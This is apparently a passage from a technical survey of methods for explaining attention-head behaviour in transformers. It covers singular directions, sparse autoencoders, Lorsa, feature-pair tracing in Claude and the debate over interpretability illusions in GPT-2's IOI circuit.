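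*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a basis that remains the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. It was a conjecture at the time that networks would be easier to interpret in this basis. For attention, a researcher could rescale the query-side and key-side activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and then take the SVD. The terms would be the same whichever coordinates the researcher started from. Rescaling requires a sample of text, so it gives up part of the advantage of using the weights alone, but comparing the directions found with and without it would show how much the choice of scale matters in practice.

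A single weight matrix can't reveal everything about a model, even in a well-chosen basis. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves, in a theoretical setting, that inspecting any single weight matrix may not be enough to distinguish two transformers that compute different functions. Sparse attention decomposition avoids part of this problem because it also uses the activations that reach the head.

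### Query–key pairs in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so their attention heads have the same kind of QK matrix as a language model's. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) applied the SVD to these matrices and treated each query direction and its key direction as a pair of interacting features.

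If the two directions in a pair are the same, the term raises the score between patches that share a feature, but if they differ, it can link one kind of patch to another, such as part of an object to its background. Pan and colleagues found that in many of the models they studied, early layers attended more to similar patches, while later layers attended increasingly to dissimilar ones. This pattern was especially clear in models trained to classify images. They also found interpretable pairs, including some that connect foreground and background.

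This is useful evidence because images have no names, verbs or IOI templates, so the interpretable directions can't be a peculiarity of one language task. But it is less direct than the evidence from the toy model, since the features of a vision transformer are unknown too. A direction 40 degrees away from a feature would still respond strongly to images that contain the feature, and a person looking at those images might describe the direction and the feature in the same way. So interpretability suggests that a singular direction is related to a feature but doesn't establish how closely they match.

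*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the query–key interaction in a vision transformer trained with labels was concentrated in a few of the directions with the largest singular values. This result is closer to the toy model than the Pythia result is, because the largest terms in Pythia often came from directions with small singular values. The features in that vision model may be more evenly spread, or the difference may come from averaging over many images instead of examining one sentence. Using the same measure on both kinds of model would help separate these explanations.

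### Features in a real language model

Franco and colleagues did not compare any singular direction with an independently established feature of a real language model, and they acknowledge that observing features directly was beyond the paper's scope. They used the sparse autoencoder directions only to estimate how unevenly GPT-2's features might be spread, and those directions are learned approximations of the features.

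They also acknowledge that some singular directions may match "cone directions", which are overrepresented among a model's features. Token vectors could have large coordinates along such a direction on almost any text, so the direction could dominate a score without representing anything specific. Subtracting the average of the competing source tokens removes whatever they all share, but doesn't remove a shared direction from the destination token.

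Franco and colleagues argue that many singular directions cannot be cone directions, because researchers have been able to interpret them. The automatic descriptions from ACC++ only partly support this argument, because many signals failed the significance test, especially in Gemma-2 2B. Those signals could be mixtures, cone directions, or features that the procedure failed to describe.

The conference version also extends the toy model to rotary encoding, which Pythia and Gemma use. Alignment could still occur, whether or not a feature's importance depended on position. This removes one objection to applying the idea to newer models, although the toy head still had known features and much simpler inputs.

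GPT-2's first layer allows a more direct test because its heads read only token and position embeddings, which are both stored in the model's weights. For example, a researcher could estimate the direction that separates names from other words and measure its angle to each head's singular directions before and after correcting for the tilt. Later layers would be harder to test because earlier components have already combined the embeddings into features that nobody has catalogued.

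## Learned alternatives to singular directions

Several groups have looked for directions that, unlike singular directions, can lie at any angle to each other and, in most cases, can outnumber the dimensions of the space. Their methods still assume that only a few directions matter at a time. Finding these directions usually requires a training run and leaves an approximation error, and some of the results describe a trained substitute for part of the model rather than the model itself.

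### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose three features lie in a plane, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a token contains only the one at 120 degrees. On two perpendicular axes, the token has coordinates −0.5 and 0.87, so one feature shows up as two terms. With a list of all three directions, we could describe the token with a single number.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list from a model's activations. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

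$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where the $w_i$ are the learned directions, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of direction $i$, $b$ is a fixed vector and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error. Training reduces the error while keeping most of the strengths at zero, either by penalising them or by allowing only the $K$ largest. The language model's own weights do not change.

SAEs have several known faults. An SAE's error can contain information that the model needs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites an experiment in which the output of an SAE with 16 million directions replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4. The resulting loss was what GPT-4 would have reached with 10% of its training compute. Many directions never become active, and penalising the strengths can make those of the active directions too small.

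Feature splitting is another problem. When researchers make the list longer, training may replace one broad direction with several narrower ones. In the extreme case, it could give each training example its own direction. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how many features the model has.

A further limit of an SAE trained on a layer's attention outputs is that it describes what the heads wrote but not why they attended where they did. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report from Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, gives this as one reason for trying other methods.

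### What the position signal in IOI contains

Attention-output SAEs nevertheless helped to answer what the position signal in IOI consists of, a question Wang and colleagues had left open in 2022. In 2024, a group of researchers applied SAEs for each attention layer of GPT-2 small to the task. They first measured the error by replacing one layer's output at a time with its reconstruction. GPT-2 kept roughly its normal preference for the right name when they replaced any of layers 1 to 6. The preference fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8, and the reconstructions of later layers distorted the predictions in other ways. The group could therefore study the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, but not the whole circuit.

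Hundreds of directions in the layer 5 SAE were active at the second mention of the repeated name on at least one of 100 prompts. When the group removed them one at a time, only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2. Two of these mattered when the repeated name first appeared before "and", and the third mattered when it first appeared after "and". All three came mainly from induction head 5.5, whose attention pattern looks the same in both cases, so a study of whole heads would probably have missed the distinction.

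The group then tested the idea without SAEs. They wrote counterfactual prompts with different names, extra words at the start, and extra words between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". At the second mention, they patched in the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from these prompts. About 93% of the logit difference remained, where 0% is the result of setting the outputs to zero. When the counterfactual changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43% remained.

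This is good evidence about GPT-2 itself, because the group used the SAE only to form the hypothesis, not to test it. It also counts against the suspicion in the 2022 study that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions. But the group's claim that the signal depends only on "and" is too strong, since 43% of the logit difference remained without the word. GPT-2 may treat "alongside" as a weaker kind of "and", or it may also track which name came first.

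The group also examined how name mover 9.9 uses the signal that inhibition head 8.6 passes on. They split 9.9's attention score from the final "to" to the second name in the sentence into contributions from pairs of SAE directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts, while terms involving an SAE's error explained about 15%. The main directions on the key side marked a name that follows "and". On the query side, directions for a repeated name before "and" raised the score, and those for a repeated name after "and" lowered it.

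An inhibition head can therefore increase 9.9's attention to the right name as well as reduce its attention to the wrong one, as the ACC++ traces also suggested. The change of sign supports the idea that GPT-2 uses one channel for both name orders. But the analysis covers only one inhibition head and one of the two names, so it doesn't rule out a separate mechanism for the other name.

### Replacing an attention layer with thousands of narrow heads

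*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a replacement for the whole attention layer. The replacement, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction from the source tokens and writes one direction to the destination token.

They designed it to deal with attention superposition, the hypothesis that one head can do several unrelated jobs and that several heads can share one job. For example, successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also handle acronyms. Jermyn and colleagues found more systematic evidence in an 18-layer model. They trained features that move between tokens through a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the trained layer usually needed two to four times as many active features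 to reach the same error. If jobs are spread across heads, the QK matrix of a single head can explain only part of why information moved.

In Lorsa, the activation of head $h$ at destination token $d$ is

$$z_{h,d} = \sum_{s \le d} A^{(h)}_{ds}\,(r_h \cdot x_s)$$

where $r_h$ is the direction the head reads and $A^{(h)}_{ds}$ is its attention weight, which it computes with a softmax from its own query and key weights. The layer then keeps the $K$ heads with the largest activations at that token, and each of them writes $z_{h,d}$ times its output direction $t_h$. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original layer's output:

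$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_{h,d}\, t_h - \text{original output}_d\Big\|^2$$

He and colleagues trained a Lorsa layer for every attention layer in two models, using a sample of 800 million tokens for each.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
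| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

Ideally, the QK matrices would have been narrow too, but the reconstruction became much worse when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. He et al. kept the original number, 64 in Pythia, and saved parameters by sharing each set of query and key weights among 64 Lorsa heads. Each group of 64 is almost an ordinary attention head whose 64 output dimensions switch on and off separately.

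A Lorsa head has to work on all kinds of text, so despite this failure, a head could still use only a few directions on a given prompt. But the result is evidence against the stronger idea that each job in an attention layer needs only one query direction and one key direction.

Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the original output unexplained when its query and key weights started from random values. When He and colleagues copied these weights from the original heads and froze them, the figure was 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa learns something that the original query and key weights do not contain. The small difference suggests that the training objective only loosely constrains attention patterns, since different query and key weights can give nearly the same error. A Lorsa head's attention to a token may therefore have different causes from the original model's, even if the layer's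 output is about right.

### Arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of Lorsa heads for arithmetic. They plotted each head's activity over a 100 × 100 grid of possible operands and described the pattern by hand. For the prompt "36+62=", six heads in layers 15 and 16 bring information about the two numbers to the equals sign:

| Number | When the three heads are active |
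|---|---|
| 36 | The first number is between 27 and 43; it ends in 4, 5 or 6; it ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | The second number ends in 2; it is between 55 and 99; it is between 38 and 63 |

The conditions identify each number only in combination. The only final digit that fits both conditions for the first number is 6, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. Similarly, 62 is the only number from 55 to 63 that ends in 2. The heads account for how the operands reach the equals sign, but not for how Llama adds them.

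The paper's description of each of these heads as corresponding to an "atomic operation" seems too simple. The head for second numbers ending in 2 also responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division when the second number is 2. He and colleagues found the heads by path patching Lorsa heads rather than Llama's own, so the causal evidence applies to Llama only to the extent that Lorsa is an accurate substitute.

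### How interpretable the heads are, and what Lorsa misses

He et al. compared Lorsa with SAEs of the same size in Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each head or feature from its strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict activity on other text. In 24 comparisons across the layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. About one of the nine significant results could be due to chance. Lorsa heads therefore seem roughly as interpretable as SAE features. The ACC++ signals did not quite reach that level on a different test.

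Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only when the next word is "you", and its output comes almost equally from Pythia's heads 5.0 and 5.7. According to an appendix, about half of Pythia's Lorsa heads correspond mainly to one original head, a quarter combine two, and the rest combine three or more. The main text's figure of only about 25% spread across several heads matches the share that combine at least three.

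Lorsa also has separate induction heads for "ve", last names and abbreviations. These may be separate operations in Pythia, or Lorsa may have split a single operation because each head can write in only one direction. Jermyn and colleagues found no preferred number of output dimensions. The groups of features that shared an attention pattern ranged smoothly from small to large, so limiting each head to one output dimension probably splits some operations that use several.

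He and colleagues report several other limits. Most Lorsa heads are inactive, so most of the computation is wasted. Heads that share query and key weights may be hard to understand on their own, and some groups of these heads have no clear theme. Lorsa's errors also correlate with those of SAEs trained on the same layers, which suggests both miss some of the same information.

Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that affect each other's attention through query or key composition failed, which is the most important limit for tracing attention. He and colleagues did recover an induction circuit from a two-layer transformer after also replacing its feedforward layers. The ICLR version of the paper (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds subtoken induction heads, which work with characters instead of whole tokens.

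Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement layer and found some interpretable heads, but they could not fix their training problems. They came to see attention patterns as the main remaining problem. The methods below decompose the query–key computation directly.

### Dictionaries trained on attention patterns

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) trained one dictionary for queries and one for keys in each of three GPT-2 small layers. Each dictionary had 2,400 features and produced the queries or keys for all 12 heads in the layer. They trained the dictionaries mainly to reproduce the original attention pattern. A standard SAE would try to reproduce the queries and keys themselves, but much of their variation affects only scores that softmax reduces to almost zero.

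They then multiplied the two dictionaries' output directions together to get a table $M$ for each head. An entry gives the score that a query feature and a key feature would add if both were present with a strength of one. Large entries can be misleading, because two features may never occur in the same text, so a second round of training learned a mask $m$ over the table:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{(d)}\, m_{ij} M_{ij}\, f_j^{(s)}$$

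Unlike a singular direction, one feature can pair with several others. In head 10.0, for instance, a key feature for names matched more than one query feature, including one for titles that usually come before a name.

The mask removed more than 99.9% of about 69 million entries, leaving 25,000 to 51,000 per layer. Much of this sparsity comes from dead features, which made up 80–95% of each dictionary. Among the features still in use, the mask removed 80–90% of the pairs. Layer 10 had 270 live query features and 466 live key features. The layer may therefore use far fewer features than its residual stream can hold, but Wynrow and Sharkey acknowledge that better training might have kept more features alive.

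Replacing GPT-2's attention patterns with the reconstructed ones kept nearly all of the performance that was lost when the pattern was removed. This test is fairly easy because removing the pattern from one layer did little damage. Many pairs were also "extremely opaque". The table describes a trained imitation of each layer's attention rather than the attention itself.

One query feature was active on a large share of tokens and made several heads attend to the first token. ACC had found GPT-2's control signals for attention sinks on the source side, at least on IOI prompts. This feature suggests that the destination token also helps determine when a head uses the sink.

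### Tracing attention in Claude through pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied a related idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and used them to rewrite both token vectors in the formula for an attention score:

$$A'_{ds} = \Big(\sum_i f_i^{(d)} w_i + b + \varepsilon_d\Big)^{\!\top} \Omega \Big(\sum_j f_j^{(s)} w_j + b + \varepsilon_s\Big)$$

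Multiplying this out gives a term for every pair of features, plus terms for the fixed vector and the errors. These terms add up exactly to the original head's score, so the researchers don't need to train a substitute for the attention layer. The division into features still depends on the SAEs.

In one example, Claude reads about visiting "Aunt Mary Sue" and later completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query features for "Mary" interact with key features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak, so the pairs behave like two separate terms of an SVD, although the method does not require this.

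In another example, Claude had to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they differed. They had expected the model to retrieve the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The heads' QK matrices also supported the distinction between match and mismatch heads, without using an SAE. Their eigenvalues were mostly positive for the heads that detect a match and mostly negative for those that detect a mismatch.

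These edits are evidence about Claude's own heads, but the analysis has significant gaps. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the analysis traced attention to a "correct answer" feature at the correct option. It could not fully explain how Claude computed that feature, because SAE errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Another difficulty is that softmax makes tokens compete for attention, so a list of the largest terms in one score does not explain why other tokens received less. Kamath and colleagues had to look for such effects by hand, whereas ACC++ includes them automatically. Kamath and colleagues also had to edit 3–10% of Claude's heads to stop it from repeating a name after "Aunt". They needed to edit fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns, presumably because later heads otherwise compensate.

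### Comparing keys that differ in one feature

A researcher who already has a feature in mind can find its query and key directions without training anything. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect a head's query vectors $q$ together with two kinds of key. The keys $k_+$ match the query on the feature of interest, and the keys $k_-$ do not. The difference between their average products with the query is

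$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_-^\top\big]$$

If the two sets of keys are otherwise alike, everything unrelated to the feature cancels. The SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives the feature's directions in the head's query space and key space. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions by counting how many singular values it takes to capture 99% of the sum of their squares. The directions for one feature are still perpendicular to each other, but each feature has its own decomposition, so the subspaces of different features can overlap.

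In toy heads with two known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each as long as both features fit in the head. When they didn't fit, the head compressed them into shared dimensions and the estimates were wrong.

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, in which one set of heads attends to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. They found only one dimension for each of five categories. This result is less informative than it looks, because $\Delta C$ would have a rank of about one for any category whose query vector barely changed between prompts. Swapping the keys' coordinates in the combined five-dimensional subspace is a better test. This shifted some, but not all, of the attention from items in the requested category to other items, and it shifted much more than a swap in a random subspace did.

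In a second task, the prompt lists which object is in each box and ends with a question, such as which box contains the jam. A head can find the box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. In the nine heads that Lee and colleagues studied, order usually took up two or three of the 128 dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect.

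These swaps act on the original model's keys, so they don't depend on a substitute. Lee and colleagues also split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and calculated how much each contributed to the attention scores. In their example, the remainder, which the method leaves unexplained, accounted for part of the scores. If the order and identity subspaces overlap, the result also depends on which one they remove first.

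The method's main limitation is that researchers must choose the feature and write suitable examples. The method can test an explanation of why a head attends to a token, but it can't suggest a feature that nobody has thought of. It also needs thousands of prompts for each analysis, whereas ACC++ can trace a single sentence.

### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from researchers at the company Goodfire, introduces a way to learn a weight matrix's rank-one terms instead of taking them from the SVD. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) writes each weight matrix as

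$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

where each product $U_c V_c^\top$ is a subcomponent and $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents miss. The vectors do not have to be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

A second network learns to predict each subcomponent's importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing a subcomponent with importance 0, completely or partly, should not change the model's predictions. Training tests this with random combinations of removals and with combinations an adversary chooses to do as much damage as possible. Other parts of the objective keep $\Delta$ small and reward explanations with few important subcomponents that are active on few tokens.

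Testing many combinations should also prevent feature splitting. If VPD replaced one mechanism with ten narrow copies and marked only one as important, the random tests would often leave the other nine switched on, and the combined output would be too large. When Goodfire varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the main setting, the number in use stayed about the same.

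They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and a typical token needed 205. The table shows how well the model works without $\Delta$ and with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
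|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removals of unimportant ones | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The complete sum, including $\Delta$, exactly equals the original model's weights, and in that sense VPD describes the original model more directly than Lorsa does. But the claim that about 200 subcomponents are enough for a token depends on the reduced model, which performs considerably worse. The importance values are also not very reliable under attack. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 25.3 after 160 steps. The Goodfire researchers argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable.

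In the model's second attention layer, VPD used 15 subcomponents for the query matrix and 48 for the key matrix, whereas the QK matrices of the layer's six heads have up to 768 pairs of singular directions in total. Most subcomponents had weight in every head. The researchers examined three behaviours in detail, and the table gives the number of each subcomponent.

| Behaviour | Query side | Key side | Heads |
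|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to the previous token | 316, active on nearly every token | 329, also active on nearly every token | Most heads, especially 1.1 |
| Attending back to punctuation and line breaks | 316 | 119, active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words | Most heads, at different distances |
| Connecting a verb such as "is" to "it" or "there" | 308, active on these verbs | 218 for "it"; 485 for "there", "here" and "it" | Mainly 1.3, with some in 1.5 |

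The evidence is strongest for the first behaviour. Removing subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents changed the average attention very little. Removing only the interaction between 316 and 329 from the scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The pairs for "it is" and "there is" are less precise, and can make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

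A search through one head's singular directions could miss this arrangement. An SVD of each head would divide the previous-token behaviour among several matrices, without showing that the same query subcomponent was responsible in all of them. The three behaviours come from one layer of a small model, so they do not show how common the arrangement is.

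## What the methods share and how well their answers hold up

All of these methods assume that a few directions account for where a head attends. They differ in where the directions come from and in what counts as a cause. In some, a signal is causal if removing it lowers an attention weight, while in others it must change the model's answer.

| Method | Source of the directions | How it selects them | Training or extra prompts | What "causal" refers to | Largest model in the study |
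|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed composition score (Merullo and colleagues) | SVD of an earlier head's OV matrix | Match with a later head's weights | Neither | Attention weight, then the answer | Pythia-160M |
| Singular vector tracing (Franco and Crovella) | SVD of the QK matrix | Size of the terms in one attention score | Neither | Attention score, then the answer | GPT-2 small |
| ACC (Franco and Crovella) | SVD of the QK matrix | Share of relative attention | Neither | Attention weight | Gemma-2 2B |
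| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | SVD of the QK matrix | Effect on the attention weight | Neither | Attention weight | Gemma-2 2B |
| Masks over weights (Ahmad and colleagues) | SVD of every weight matrix | Learned mask | Both | Answer | GPT-2 small |
| Masks over activations (Prakash and colleagues) | SVD of stored activations | Learned mask | Both | Answer | Llama-3-70B |
| DAS (Geiger and colleagues) | Training | Training | Both | Answer | A fine-tuned BERT |
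| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | SVD of a difference between average query–key products | Size of the singular values | Contrasting prompts | Attention weight | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Feature pairs (Kamath and colleagues) | SAEs on the residual stream | Size of the terms in one attention score | Training | Attention score, then the answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Lorsa (He and colleagues) | Trained replacement layer | Largest activations at each token | Training | Output of the replacement | Llama-3.1-8B |

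Taking directions from the weights requires little compute, but the studies that do so have mostly used small models. Prakash and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they took their directions from stored activations.

### Three descriptions of the signal to head 9.9

Three lines of work describe the signal that name mover 9.9 uses to choose between the two names in an IOI sentence. Merullo and colleagues could make 9.9 avoid either the first name or the second by scaling one direction in the output of head 8.10. The SAE study of GPT-2's attention layers found directions that depend on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". On a prompt where the correct name comes second, ACC++ traced 9.9's attention to a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair".

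In ordinary IOI sentences, the second name is always also the name after "and" and the second item in a pair, as "John" is in "Mary and John". Only prompts that separate these properties can show which of them GPT-2 uses.

The descriptions also apply to different places. Merullo and colleagues' switch is on the query side, at the final "to". A query can pick out the second name only if that name's key marks it as second, and Merullo and colleagues infer that GPT-2 may store such an index in the keys. The SAE and ACC++ analyses describe both this mark and the matching signal at "to", so the switch is compatible with both accounts.

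It is still unclear what the mark represents. In the SAE study, replacing "and" with "alongside" weakened the signal without removing it. This fits a mark for items in a pair better than a mark for name order alone or the word "and" alone, because "alongside" still joins two names, though less typically.

The passages that most activated the ACC++ signal from head 8.6 to 9.9 also support the broader description. Most come from code and mathematics and contain pairs such as "arr1" and "arr2", "ballX" and "ballY", or two symbols with the subscripts 1 and 2. Several have no "and" between the items. But these are the strongest examples from thousands of documents, and on IOI prompts the same direction might still depend mainly on "and".

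There is separate evidence for a single channel at "to". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to find one direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Swapping the values along it between sentences with opposite name orders switched the model's preferred name in 74.8% of cases. They also used a gradient to calculate the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. This direction required no training and had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the first. (It is also the single vector with which Merullo and colleagues compared their inhibition channel.)

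The three descriptions therefore look more like one finding at different levels of generality than three separate findings, at least when the correct name comes second. A researcher could easily check this by measuring the angles between the output directions of 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 and the singular directions in the ACC++ signals, since all are fixed vectors in the same 768-dimensional space. Sentences such as "Mary met John at the store" could then help distinguish the effect of order from that of pairing, because "John" is the second name but not the second item in a pair.

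### Causing attention and causing the answer

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the DAS search in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and then looked for the name-order signal in smaller parts of the model. The table shows how often swapping one trained direction switched the answer.

| Where they swapped the direction | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| Any single head in layer 8 | 0% |
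| Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together | Less than 20% |
| All attention output from layer 8 | About 48% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | About 70% |

These swaps use values from real sentences, whereas Merullo and colleagues pushed the output of head 8.10 well away from its normal value and measured head 9.9's attention. Head 8.10 can therefore control where 9.9 attends, even though 8.10's normal output isn't enough to switch the answer. The signal in the residual stream seems to be the sum of contributions from many heads.

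Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in the next layer. When they looked for name order in the queries, head 9.9 contributed more to the result than any other head in layer 9. But swapping the information about the correct name in 9.9's output never switched the answer. They needed up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads to get close to the layer's best result. Their measure counts only complete switches, so 9.9 may still have made the other name more likely.

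A complete explanation of head 9.9's attention can therefore explain little of the answer, which also depends on what the head copies and on the rest of the model. A signal can also change the answer by altering the values a head copies, without changing any attention weight. An ACC++ circuit would omit this signal because its connections represent only causes of attention, but a mask trained on the model's predictions could keep it.

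Even for attention alone, the criterion allows very different lists of causes. On the Gender Pronoun task in Gemma-2 2B, ACC's circuits had 806 connections on average and ACC++'s had seven. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 263 and 28. Each list meets its own method's cut-off, but that does not show which one contains the signals that matter for the pronoun.

### How an intervention can wake a dormant pathway

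Judging signals by their effect on the answer carries a different risk, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion. A patched direction may combine two unrelated ones. The first differs between the two prompts but is causally disconnected, meaning that no later component uses it. The second can change the output but is normally dormant, meaning that its value hardly differs between the prompts. Patching along the combination uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the value of the dormant one, which can then change the output.

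Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number $x$ and returns the same number:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Normally, only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because the output ignores $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run with the input 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output, $2h_2 + h_3$, is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, even though $h_3$ is still 1.

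In GPT-2, they looked for the same effect in feedforward layer 8, which lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected from the output. The 2022 circuit study had found that this layer contributes little to IOI, but DAS still found a direction there that seemed to carry the name order.

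| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feedforward layer lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the one in the residual stream kept most of its own. Patching the whole feedforward layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. Finding an effective direction is therefore poor evidence that the layer learned to represent name order.

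They expect the problem to be common in feedforward layers between two communicating heads. They consider the residual stream safer because every update to a token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues obtained much the same measurements, including a 4% switching rate for the trained direction in feedforward layer 8, but they reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so Wu and colleagues expect real representations to have disconnected parts too. They think the intervention reveals a fact about how the network represents information.

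Their main technical argument is that the test can reject a sound explanation. In the toy network, the obvious explanation is $h_3$, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With this shorter vector, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ seems to fail the test.

This failure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction with a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives exactly 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse, but it removes the failure. The dormant combination also passes:

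| Direction | Output when patching the whole direction | Readable part at its original length | Readable part rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ alone | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ combined | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

So the test can't identify the sound direction in this network. The network has a single output, so its weights read along only one line, and the readable parts of both directions lie on that line. The test fails for this reason, not the one Wu and colleagues give. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feedforward layer has 768 outputs.

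Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the fall in logit difference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an intervention lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so if intervening on one consistently removes half of a large difference, that matters even if it can't switch the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, so the percentage is most useful alongside the original difference and the number of answers that switched.

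A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is easier to criticise. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they trained a direction to change "Paris" to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and did the same for other pairs of facts. But they trained and tested each direction on a single pair, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the direction may simply return the other prompt's answer.

The disagreement over the word is partly about which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the dormant combination look like the sound direction. They keep the ordinary division into heads and feedforward layers because these tend to do different jobs in real models. They also doubt that every feedforward layer between two communicating heads helps carry the signal, although their patching results, taken at face value, would imply this. This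 argument is persuasive for the layer as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a small real contribution from any particular layer.

### Whether singular directions have the same problem

Directions taken from the reading head's own weights avoid the original form of the problem. Every query-side singular direction with a non-zero singular value lies entirely in the 64-dimensional space that the head's query matrix reads, so it has no part that the head always ignores.

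The gradient direction from Makelov and colleagues supports this reasoning, because it comes from the name movers' attention scores. About 98% of its length lay in the 192-dimensional space that the three name movers' queries read, compared with about 50% for a random direction. Patching only that part still lowered the logit difference by 106.5%, while patching the full direction lowered it by 111.5%.

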